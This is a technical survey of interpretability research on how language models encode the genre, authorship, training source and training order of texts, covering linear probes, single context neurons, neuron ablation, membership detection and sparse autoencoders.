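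A linear classifier was first trained to distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. Accuracy rose with excerpt length and layer depth, from poor with few tokens or in early layers to above 90% with long excerpts in the deeper layers. The pattern recurred in three other small models and in the larger Qwen3-14B. The theory of accumulating evidence predicts this pattern. The result supports the theory more strongly than the same trend in averaged activations would, because word counts alone can't produce the trend at a single token.

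A nonlinear probe sorted 128-token excerpts from 13 books with 75% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing. One book was in French, which makes it easy to identify. The errors clustered by author. Confusion between books by the same author was 45.6% for Hawthorne, 44.8% for Woolf and 37.5% for Austen, but only 6.6% for Melville. Confusion with other authors' books was between 1.5% and 3.3%. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors encode an author's style, because each author's books cover different subjects.

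Their further tests make this less clear. When they shuffled blocks of the text, with blocks as small as a single token, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 92% and 100%, so it was relying mainly on vocabulary. They also trained a probe to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French, where it reached 79%, and applied it to English translations of the same novels, where it reached 82%. Translation replaces an author's French words but keeps the characters, settings and events, as well as some of the style, such as the narrator's point of view. To control for topic, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write novels in a nineteenth-century style on the same six themes, and linear classifiers still separated the two models' prose. This is a better control, although novels on the same theme can still differ in their specific content.

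The training and validation excerpts came from the same novels, so this design has the sibling problem too. The study is also about authorship, which is relevant to genre only by analogy, because both are properties of a whole text that can't be identified from a single token.

### Fiction genres and authors

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) studied both genre and authorship. Their genre corpus has 30 Project Gutenberg novels, six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. Their authorship corpus has 81 novels by 27 writers. Each passage is a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. They held out one novel per genre and one per author from training.

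Most of the classifiers are fine-tuned models, so training changed the network's own parameters. The results therefore show what a model can learn to recognise, and are only indirect evidence of what its activations contained before fine-tuning. The two strongest classifiers were Llama-3 with eight billion parameters and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model that reads the whole input before producing any output.

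| | Genre | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 5 | 27 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 20% | 3.7% |
| Best models, all test sentences | over 70% | over 50% |
| Best models, held-out novels only | about 50% | about 24% |

Performance drops in the last row because the classifier is tested on new books, and part of what it learns from a novel such as *Dracula* is specific to that novel. Every method that Hicke and Mimno tried, including the classifiers that only count words, did worse on the held-out novels. Any probe could get a similarly inflated score if tested on chunks from texts that also supplied its training data. The genre figure for new books is uncertain because it is based on 300 sentences from five novels.

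The models classified genre more accurately than authorship, but genre had fewer classes. Relative to chance, they did better on authorship, at about 6.5 times chance against 2.5 for genre. That comparison unfairly favours authorship, because accuracy on five genre classes cannot exceed five times chance. The models covered about 38% of the distance between chance and perfect accuracy on genre, and about 21% on authorship.

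Given a sentence and the list of genres, the base Llama-3 model identified the right genre 57% of the time without fine-tuning, and the base Flan-T5 XL model did so 44% of the time. Memorization could explain some of Llama-3's accuracy, since it also identified the author of 42% of the sentences in the genre corpus. Flan-T5 XL identified the author of only 0.22%, so its genre accuracy more likely reflects some general patterns in how horror or science fiction is written.

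Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences to see which changes lowered accuracy. Removing capital letters and punctuation slightly reduced accuracy in identifying authors but had almost no effect on genre, perhaps because punctuation is a personal habit. Masking proper nouns slightly reduced accuracy on both tasks. Masking common function words and shuffling the word order reduced it most, and on shuffled text Flan-T5 XL did worse than a classifier that only counts words. This seems to contradict Sarfati and colleagues, whose probes still worked on shuffled text. The set-up may explain the difference. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on intact sentences and tested them on altered ones, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

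They conclude that authorial style is easier to characterise than genre, and that genre may consist more of broad topical trends than of fine linguistic detail. Part of their evidence is that the model did best on authors whose word use was most distinctive, while they found no such link for genres. With only five genres, though, a real link would be hard to detect. They also note that the novels date from 1726 to 2003, so some of what looks like genre may be period style.

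Fantasy and mystery novels are the same kind of document, with chapters, dialogue and a narrator. They differ largely in what happens in the story, so topic unsurprisingly matters a lot in distinguishing them. This doesn't imply that topic would explain the difference between a novel and a patent.

### Distinctions with and without direct evidence

The best-supported distinctions are the broad ones between code, instructions, explanation, narrative and speech in generated text, followed by the main registers of web pages and a handful of fiction genres. Probes can detect narrow differences of register just as easily. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to detect whether a prompt contained wording associated with men or with women. Their accuracy peaked above 0.975, whether the name signed at the end suggested a man or a woman. Accuracy at layer 0 was about 0.50,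 which is strange because the researchers averaged over tokens, and averaged token vectors ought to reflect how often each word appears.

The evidence that models distinguish legal prose is much weaker than its distinctive style might suggest. Of these studies, only Aharoni and Goldberg's includes legal text, all of it European Union legislation, and their clustering compared it with text on medicines and software, scripture and film dialogue. None of the studies tests whether a model distinguishes a contract from a judgment, or a statute on food labelling from a magazine article on the same subject.

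No study here probes for real instant messages either. The closest classes are subtitles, which are scripted talk; a "speech" class of text that Mistral wrote and GPT-4 labelled; and CORE's discussion class, which has 832 texts and no separate published score. Academic papers, patents and private letters also lack classes of their own. Labelling texts by training source could fill part of the gap, since the Pile includes court opinions and chat logs.

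## Recovering the training source from neurons and activations

Recovering a text's training source can mean several things. Given the background section of a US patent on a bicycle brake, a researcher might ask about resemblance, meaning whether the activations show that the text reads like a patent. That question has an answer even for a patent filed yesterday, which no existing model has trained on. A researcher might instead ask about membership, meaning whether this particular patent was in the model's training data, or about training order, meaning whether the model trained on it early or late.

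Of resemblance, membership and training order, only resemblance concerns the kind of document. The other two matter here because researchers look for them in the same activations with similar classifiers, and a detector built for one property can score well by using another.

### Probes restricted to a few neurons

The most detailed work on resemblance at the level of single neurons is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). It studied seven sizes of Pythia, a family of base models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. EleutherAI trained every size on the same data in the same order.

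An ordinary linear probe can use every entry of an activation vector, which gives it enough freedom to approximate a word-count classifier. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each probe at most *k* neurons from a single layer:

p = sigmoid(Σ_{j ∈ S} w_j a_j + b), where the set S has at most *k* members

Here a_j is the activation of neuron *j*, and every neuron outside S has a weight of zero. When *k* is 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. It can compute very little itself, so a high score means the neuron already tracks something close to the label.

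They probed neurons instead of the residual stream because each neuron passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes training more likely to give it a meaning of its own. Nothing comparable applies to individual entries of the residual stream.

A layer with thousands of neurons has too many subsets to test them all. The simplest alternative is to subtract each neuron's average activation on the other texts from its average on the target texts, and keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences. Gurnee and colleagues compared this method with slower ones on more than 100 properties, from parts of speech to programming languages. Averaged over models and properties, it had an F1 of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight. A search designed to find the provably best set scored 0.83 and 0.90. Eight neurons picked at random reached 0.76, so much of the information about most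 properties is spread across a layer, and a good score from a few neurons isn't remarkable by itself.

Three of their label sets describe whole passages. One gives the programming language of GitHub files, and another gives the language of European Parliament proceedings. The third gives which of nine Pile sources a passage came from: GitHub, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, FreeLaw (court opinions), Hacker News, arXiv papers, emails from the energy company Enron, or the US Patent and Trademark Office. For the source labels, they took 8,413 passages of up to 512 tokens from the Pile's test set, starting each at a random point in its document. This removes most titles, letterheads and case numbers, which would often reveal the source. They averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and trained a yes-or-no probe for each label.

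### Neurons for French, Go and patents

A single neuron in the middle layers was enough to identify many of these labels. Gurnee and colleagues closely examined three such neurons, one each for French, the programming language Go and US patents. Each is a context neuron, meaning it is active on tokens in its own kind of text and mostly inactive elsewhere.

A neuron that is active only on French nouns also has a high average activation on French passages, so the average can't distinguish it from a neuron that is active throughout French text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation on every token, and found that the neurons are active throughout the text, not only on one class of words.

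They also compared the same token in different kinds of text. The word `return` is a keyword in many programming languages, but in the one-billion-parameter model, neuron 3108 of layer 6 is active on it in Go code and inactive on it in the other languages. Since the token is identical each time, the difference must come from the earlier text. The neuron may help later layers predict what follows, because Go functions often end with `return nil, err`, which would make no sense in Python.

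Networks have many more properties to represent than they have neurons, so neurons often respond to several unrelated things, an arrangement called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found it in the early layers, where groups of neurons together detect two-word phrases such as "social security" and each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases. That works because only one phrase can end at a given token, so a shared neuron rarely has to represent two at once. But French is present at every token of a French text, alongside the meaning of each word, so a shared neuron would constantly mix the two signals. A dedicated neuron for French avoids this interference.

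That argument applies less well to genres. A text is rarely both Python code and a romance novel, and Gurnee and colleagues use that pair to illustrate how one neuron might respond to two contexts, with other information in the residual stream distinguishing them. A neuron that responds only to patents in a test of nine sources could therefore also respond to an untested tenth.

They also expect that a model has to infer a property, such as whether text is in French or is Python code, from many small clues, and that it may treat the property as a continuous quantity tied to the probability that the property holds. This is very close to the belief over sources that the mixture formula requires. Testing this would mean tracking a context neuron from the first token of a passage to see whether its activation rises with the evidence, which their averages and histograms don't show.

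*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a similar neuron in a second model family. The neuron is active in medical text such as PubMed abstracts and inactive in non-medical text. It might respond to the genre of the abstract or only to the topic of medicine.

### Where the neurons and the labels part ways

Many of the code neurons become inactive inside code comments. A comment has the same source label as the rest of its GitHub file, but programmers write comments in ordinary English. These neurons therefore seem to follow the language of the current line more than the document's origin. The French neuron makes the opposite error, activating on French names in text that isn't French.

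The data have similar problems. Files on GitHub often open with a licence, so Gurnee and colleagues left the first 50 tokens out of the averages for the programming-language probes. That didn't help much with HTML and XML, which can contain long stretches of plain text and had the lowest accuracy. With the Parliament texts, they worried that a French neuron might respond to the style or subject of French parliamentary speech rather than to the language itself. This doubt is stronger for the source labels, because patents, emails and Stack Exchange answers differ in topic, layout and register.

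One of their examples shows how misleading a good score can be. A neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of everything that activated it, and the rest were section headings. The probe had hardly ever needed to tell the two apart, because headings are rare among randomly chosen tokens that aren't titles. The patent probe had a harder test, since its negative examples included court opinions and scientific papers, which share some of the formality and technical vocabulary of patents. The negative examples didn't include contracts, technical standards or product manuals.

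Gurnee and colleagues plot the score of the best single neuron for each label, including every Pile source, against model size, and the curves differ between labels. Some context properties have a dedicated neuron only in models that are large enough. Others may split across several neurons as models grow. The paper's example is text in capital letters, for which a larger model can have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and people shouting online. Similarly, a larger model might have one neuron for chemical patents and another for software patents, and each would score worse on the label "patent" than a smaller model's single patent neuron. A low score for the best single neuron could therefore mean that the model represents the source in finer categories than the label does.

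They are also careful about calling any of these neurons pure, because proving that a neuron responds to only one thing would require defining that thing exactly and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions.

### Removing one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated single neurons by setting their activations to zero on every token, then measured how much the model's loss rose. Ablating a context neuron clearly worsened predictions on the kind of text it responds to and barely changed predictions on other kinds, so the models do use these neurons.

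The effect was much smaller in the larger model. In the model with 70 million parameters, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues don't say which neuron the second figure refers to. Their additional examples of language neurons come from the smallest model and those of source neurons from the largest, so the comparison may be between French in one model and a source such as patents in the other. Part of the drop from 8% to 0.2% could then be because French is easier to isolate than a variety of English.

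Model size probably still explains much of the difference. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two data points can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with larger models dividing the job among many neurons, so that no single neuron matters much.

Researchers have since largely moved from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders, which look for directions that need not line up with any neuron. The evidence may not have justified so large a shift. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the features that autoencoders learn, and they use neurons to trace which parts of a model produce a given behavior.

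### Academic subjects against languages and code

If larger models spread a context over many neurons, the natural experiment is to remove a whole group of them. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, did this for two kinds of category. The first was academic subject, with exam questions on quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second, which they call "language and modality", covered English, computer code, Spanish and Chinese. They used assistant versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 neurons in total.

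They first computed each neuron's selectivity share. Let M_{d,n} be the average absolute activation of neuron *n* on texts from domain *d*. The neuron's share for that domain is

σ_{d,n} = M_{d,n} / Σ_{d′} M_{d′,n}

where the sum runs over all four domains. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each domain, and one that is active in a single domain has a share of 1 there. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron selective if its largest share exceeds 0.60. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 0.9 on Chinese and 0.2 on each of the others has a share of 0.9/1.5, exactly 0.60, so it sits right on the threshold. They set aside the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall, since removing those harms everything.

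For each domain they took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for it, which comes to 9,175 neurons in Mistral-7B, and set them all to zero. They measured the resulting damage as

Δ(d′ → d) = loss on *d* without the neurons of d′ − loss on *d* without an equally large random set

Subtracting the damage from removing a random set of neurons corrects for the harm that losing any 2% of neurons would do. With four domains, the results form a 4×4 table called the damage matrix. Each row is a domain whose neurons were removed, and each column is a domain tested. If every domain depends on its own neurons, the diagonal entries are large and the others are near zero.

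For languages and code, removing the neurons selected for one source mainly hurt the model's predictions on that source. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 0.60 threshold, depending on the model. Removing a source's neurons raised the loss on that source by an average of 1.82 nats per token in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, while the average change on other sources stayed within 0.06 of zero. A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural, so an increase of 1.82 nats means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about six. Removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. Guessing evenly among Mistral's roughly 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4 nats, so the altered model was probably predicting Chinese about as badly as a random guesser.

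For academic subjects, no neuron passed the threshold, and 99% of neurons had a largest share of 0.388 or less. Yet a linear probe identified the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. Information can therefore be easy to read from activations even when no neuron is reserved for it, because a probe adds up thousands of slight preferences and the sums can be reliable.

Removing a subject's neurons tended to hurt that subject somewhat more than the others. In the damage matrices for subjects, the average on the diagonal was up to 2.4 times the average elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues call these matrices flat, which is a little too strong, but the preference was weak compared with the language results, where the ratio ran from 37 to several hundred.

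The language groups barely overlap, which they also cite, but this adds little because the method almost guarantees it. A neuron's four shares must sum to 1, so a neuron with a high share for Spanish can't also have a high share for Chinese. The subject groups hardly overlapped either, with at most 1.6% of neurons in common, but they had no comparable function.

### Code neurons and arithmetic

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the altered models on 150 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

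| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| random set | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than removing the random set, although the problems are in English prose. On 150 questions, a score near one third has a standard error of about four points, so drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. The exceptions are in Llama, whose score fell 13.3 points without its English neurons and 10 points without its Chinese ones.

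Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. However, the experiment would give much the same results if the group contained neurons for digits, operators and step-by-step layout. Their code sample was MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, which have more of these features than English encyclopedia articles or translated sentences do. Either way, the neurons that respond most to code are also used for other texts, so neurons selected by their response to one kind of text can be needed for other kinds too. For example, removing a group of "patent" neurons might also make a model worse at handling scientific papers.

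### Where English genres fall

Armstrong and colleagues explain both results by how much the domains' tokens overlap. Chinese, Spanish, English and code use largely different tokens, so training on Chinese keeps adjusting parameters that the other domains rarely need, and over billions of tokens some neurons become specialized. Biology and physics questions are both in English, with similar sentences and overlapping vocabulary, so they adjust mostly the same parameters. On this view, groups of dedicated neurons form only for domains whose tokens already differ in the training data.

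Genres of English are somewhere between these cases, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't test any. They acknowledge that four broad subjects may be too coarse, and that categories based on corpora might reveal structure at an intermediate level. The Pile's source labels are such categories, and Pythia's patent neuron suggests that at least one English genre has its own neurons.

The patent neuron doesn't contradict the finding on subjects, because the two experiments varied different things. Armstrong and colleagues changed the topic but held the genre roughly constant, since every text was an exam question. Gurnee and colleagues compared patents with emails, court opinions and forum posts, which differ in genre and layout as well as topic. Patents also have distinctive wording throughout, such as *embodiment*, *wherein* and *the present invention*, which sets them apart at the token level.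 If the principle is right, a variety of English should have more dedicated neurons the more its everyday wording differs from that of other varieties. Code should have the most, then perhaps patents and court opinions, with news reports and opinion columns among the fewest. Probes on averaged activations follow a similar order, doing best on code and stories and much worse on overlapping web registers.

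The medical neuron in GPT-2 is harder to reconcile with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who found no selective neuron for biomedicine, one of their four subjects, in any of their models. The neuron may respond to the style of PubMed abstracts, in which case anatomy exam questions would not activate it. If it instead responds to medicine as a topic, the difference must come from the models or the methods. Running medical exam questions through GPT-2 would help decide between these explanations.

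For subjects, Armstrong and colleagues averaged activations over single questions without their answer options and measured damage by lost accuracy. For languages and code, they used 512-token segments and measured damage by the model's loss. The difference in length matters because a neuron that becomes active only after a few dozen tokens of evidence would have little chance to activate in a short question. The researchers had a good reason to drop the answer options. In a pilot run with full multiple-choice prompts, the last-token activations grouped the questions by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by content.

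Some neurons in the language groups may also have a different function from the patent neuron. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where a model turns its internal state into a choice of next token. Many of them may help to produce Spanish or Chinese words instead of identifying the language. Removing them would severely damage the model's predictions in those languages, regardless of how it recognizes the languages. English genres share nearly all of their output vocabulary, so removing the neurons for one genre should do far less damage, even if the model identifies that genre perfectly.

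Running the Armstrong experiment on Pile sources would therefore most likely find a small number of selective neurons for patents and a few other distinctive sources, and removing a source's neurons would do modest damage to the model's performance on that source. Removing one neuron from the largest Pythia model raised the loss by 0.2%, which fits this expectation but is only one measurement of one neuron. None of these studies removed a whole group of neurons for one genre of English and measured the effect on other genres.

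### Whether a text was in the training data

Gurnee and colleagues point out that neurons for Pile sources could indicate whether an input comes from the training distribution or a test distribution. They call this a minimal precursor of situational awareness, a model's ability to recognize its own circumstances. Deciding whether a particular text was in the training data is a separate task, because a patent neuron should be just as active on a patent the model has never trained on. That task matters for copyright disputes and for checking that test questions haven't leaked into training.

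*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data from the neurons it activates. The method, NA-PDD, starts with 100 texts that the model is known to have trained on and 100 that it is not. A neuron counts as active on a text if its output exceeds 1.0. A neuron that is active on the training texts more than 1.5 times as often as on the others is a "member" neuron, and one with the reverse pattern is a "non-member" neuron. The method keeps the ten layers in which member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons. For a new text, it computes the fraction of each type that is active, averages each fraction over those layers, and divides the member average by the non-member average. A high ratio counts as evidence that the text was in the training data.

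Tang and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Training texts | Non-training texts | AUC of NA-PDD |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | abstracts chosen by release date | 57.2% (TinyLLaMA-1.1B), 59.3% (OpenLLaMA-13B) |
| Wikipedia | articles chosen by release date | 75.8% (Pythia-2.8B), 71.6% (OPT-6.7B) |
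| CC-News articles | articles translated into French and back | 92.4% (Pythia-2.8B), 92.1% (OPT-6.7B) |
| CC-News articles | articles with 15% of tokens replaced | 98.8% (Pythia-2.8B), 95.2% (OPT-6.7B) |
| CC-News articles | articles rewritten by a language model | 99.6% (Pythia-2.8B), 99.7% (OPT-6.7B) |

NA-PDD was the best of the ten methods on every row, but on abstracts it did little better than chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that technical text is harder to memorize. The scores above 90% all come from CC-News, a collection of news articles, where the two halves of the test set differ in how they were written.

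Tang and colleagues built the CC-News test to fix a flaw in older ones. When non-training texts are newer than training texts, a detector can succeed by relying on the date. They took all the articles from August 2017, left half unchanged, and had other models alter the rest, so that no altered text could have been in the training data. This removed the difference in date but introduced a difference in style, because the altered half had passed through a translator, a word replacer or a paraphrasing model. A detector could reach a high score by picking up the stilted phrasing and odd word choices in that half. The most heavily rewritten set also has the highest scores, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits memory.

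Another reason for doubt is that the method scored about as well on Pythia as on OPT, a family of open models from Meta that trained on CC-News. Tang and colleagues treat CC-News as part of Pythia's training data too, but it isn't one of the Pile's 22 sources. Some of the same articles could still have entered the Pile through its general web pages. If the method's scores depended mainly on memory of the original articles, they would probably differ more between the two models.

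A fairer test would use two sets of unaltered texts from the same source and period, with only one set in the training data. The Pile has a held-out portion for this purpose. Both sets would be equally typical of their source, so a neuron that responds to news in general couldn't distinguish them. Until someone runs NA-PDD on matched texts like these, its results on CC-News are better evidence that neurons respond to machine-altered prose than that they reveal training data.

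### When a model trained on something

The confound is easier to exclude for training order, because researchers can control the order themselves. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets in succession. The data were questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when and where each was born. The researchers replaced each name with a random string, so the model could not use what it had already learned about the person, and put each person in only one data set. The data sets had the same kinds of question and the same layout, so a string such as *sjdhf* differed from strings in other data sets only in when the model trained on it.

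After the sixth stage of fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model a new question about each string and recorded the activations at the last token. They averaged the activations by stage and projected the six averages onto a plane, where they formed a nearly straight line in the order of training. The lines from four runs with different strings and questions were roughly parallel, which suggests a single direction for recency that may have existed before the fine-tuning.

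They then trained linear probes to tell which of two stages a string came from. On held-out strings, the probe separated the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, a workshop abstract of the same work, reports 90% accuracy for a simpler version with two stages. After further fine-tuning on questions about training stages, the model itself gave the correct stage about 80% of the time for strings that were not in those questions.

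Control runs by Krasheninnikov and colleagues rule out several trivial explanations. Probe accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, when it had no fine-tuning, and when the labels were shuffled. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and, at about 85% accuracy, in Llama-3.1-8B with a lighter form of fine-tuning. They report that differences in loss, activation size and confidence don't fully account for the effect.

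It is less clear exactly what the direction measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model once more on an earlier stage, that stage's point moved to the most recent end of the line, so the direction doesn't record first exposure. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five also moved its point towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters. The order persisted through 30 further passes over all six sets mixed together, which made every string equally recent, though the probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 63% and then stayed nearly level. Simple recency can't explain the remaining accuracy, and the researchers leave its cause open.

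The direction is somewhat related to membership, since a line from strings the model had never trained on to strings it had trained on also put the six stages in the right order. Detecting whether a model has trained on something and how recently it did so may therefore rely partly on the same mechanism, or both may reflect some internal measure of familiarity.

The point in training at which a model saw a text does not indicate the text's genre. All six data sets had the same format, register and type of content, so a genre probe trained on these stages would have no genre differences to detect. Similarly, a model can train on two patents at different times, though both are the same kind of text.

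In practice, a probe could confuse a text's register with how recently the model trained on that kind of text. Developers usually shuffle base-model training data, and the result for mixed data suggests that a recency direction would then carry no information about genre. But an assistant model trains on dialogues and instructions after its base data, so conversation is both a register and the most recent kind of training text, and a probe for conversational text might rely on either. Comparing the probe's scores on the assistant and on its base model could help separate the two, although further training can also sharpen the model's representation of the register itself.

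## Sparse-autoencoder features for kinds of document

Probes and neuron searches start from a list of labels, so they find only distinctions that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then read the texts that activate each direction to work out what it tracks. An SAE could therefore find kinds of document that no corpus compiler thought to label.

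### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

An SAE is a small network with two layers, which researchers train on the activations of a frozen language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a first layer, the encoder, that gives every feature *i* a strength:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here *x* is the activation at one token, the SAE learns *w_i* and *b_i*, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is the formula of a linear probe with ReLU in place of the sigmoid. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions:

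x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The vector d_i is the direction of feature *i*. Because the dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, many different sums could rebuild the same activation. Training picks among them by minimizing

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, stops the SAE from evading the charge by making strengths tiny and directions long.

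Suppose the word *the* in a mathematics textbook has the activation x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). An SAE has four features, each with a direction of length 1:

| Feature | Direction | w · x | Strength after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematical prose | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| the word *the* | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| unrelated | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| unrelated | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |

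For simplicity, each w_i equals d_i, each b_i is −0.1 and b_dec is zero. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.90), and its squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty for the two active features is 0.28, so the total loss is 0.30.

The sparsity penalty also favors merging features. To rebuild *x* exactly, the features for mathematical prose and for *the* need strengths of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. A single feature pointing along *x* would need a strength of only √5, or about 2.24. If the dictionary has room for a feature meaning "*the* in mathematical prose", using it for this token gives a smaller penalty than using separate features for the word and the kind of text.

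### What the first dictionaries contained

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer that had been trained on the Pile. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many of the SAE features were far more specific, and several responded to a particular kind of text.

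"Towards Monosemanticity" examined the features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols) most closely, because a program can check whether a string belongs to one of these categories. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. This share rose with the feature's activation, from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

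The share would rise like this if the feature's strength measured confidence about the kind of text. Templeton and colleagues raise that possibility for features in a larger model, but they also suggest that weak activations may come from related concepts or flaws in the SAE. The DNA feature's behavior may be further evidence that strength reflects confidence. It was sometimes inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence but was the only active feature by the end of a long one, which would make sense if the model needs some evidence to identify a source.

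The number of features for one kind of text depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64. With 4,096 there were three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They call this feature splitting, so counting an SAE's features can't establish how many genres a model distinguishes.

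The word *the* shows the same splitting in prose. The smallest dictionary had a feature for *the* in mathematical text, which made words such as *denominator* and *theorem* more likely to follow. A larger one had separate features for *the* in machine learning (followed by *dataset* or *classifier*), in abstract algebra (*quotient*, *subgroup*) and in gravitation and field theory (*Lagrangian*, *spacetime*). One dictionary contained over a hundred features that responded mainly to *the* in different contexts. One reason for this is the merging reward in the loss. Another, according to Bricken and colleagues, is that the model itself uses different features of this sort to predict different next words.

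They also tested whether a feature changes what the model writes. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. The model switched from counting to Arabic script. Removing the feature made Arabic characters less likely in Arabic text. A change of script is an easy case because a few characters are enough to recognize it, but the test shows that the feature affects the model's output and doesn't only describe the input.

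As a further control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Most of the features they could interpret fired on a single token, such as *file*. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as code or LaTeX. As with probes on random networks, some information about the kind of text was present even without a trained language model.

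Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

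Some of the new features respond to code, including a kind that tracks type signatures, which declare what a function accepts and returns. But the paper mainly highlights features that respond to a subject whatever the form of the text. One responds both to code with security flaws and to prose discussing such flaws. Others respond to the same concept in several languages and even in images. These features track topic across genres, the reverse of what a genre detector must do. Larger dictionaries may well contain features for legal prose or letters, but the best-documented features in these two studies are for scripts, encodings and subjects.

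### A document-level property and a token-level method

A standard SAE receives one activation at a time, and its loss does not depend on how its features behave on neighboring tokens. Genre is a property of a whole document. Attention can bring information about genre into a token's activation, but the loss does not reward the SAE for representing that information in a single feature. The information may instead be spread over features for *the* in patents, commas in patents and *wherein*, each active only briefly. Even the Arabic feature, which represents a property visible in nearly every character, was inactive on the common prefix *al-*, where a different Arabic feature was active.

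Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, give examples of what standard SAEs recover instead, such as a feature for the word *The* at the start of a sentence. They consider the possibility that language models simply lack richer structure, and argue that the training method is the more likely culprit. Their remedy divides the dictionary in two. The first 20% of features must rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and the rest fill in what is missing. An extra term in the loss then applies only to the 20%. With z_t for their strengths at token *t* and *s* for cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, the term for text *i* in a batch of *N* is

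−log [exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾)]

plus a mirror-image term. It is small when a token's features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts. A mere penalty on change would allow features that are constant everywhere and say nothing. The comparison with other texts rules that out.

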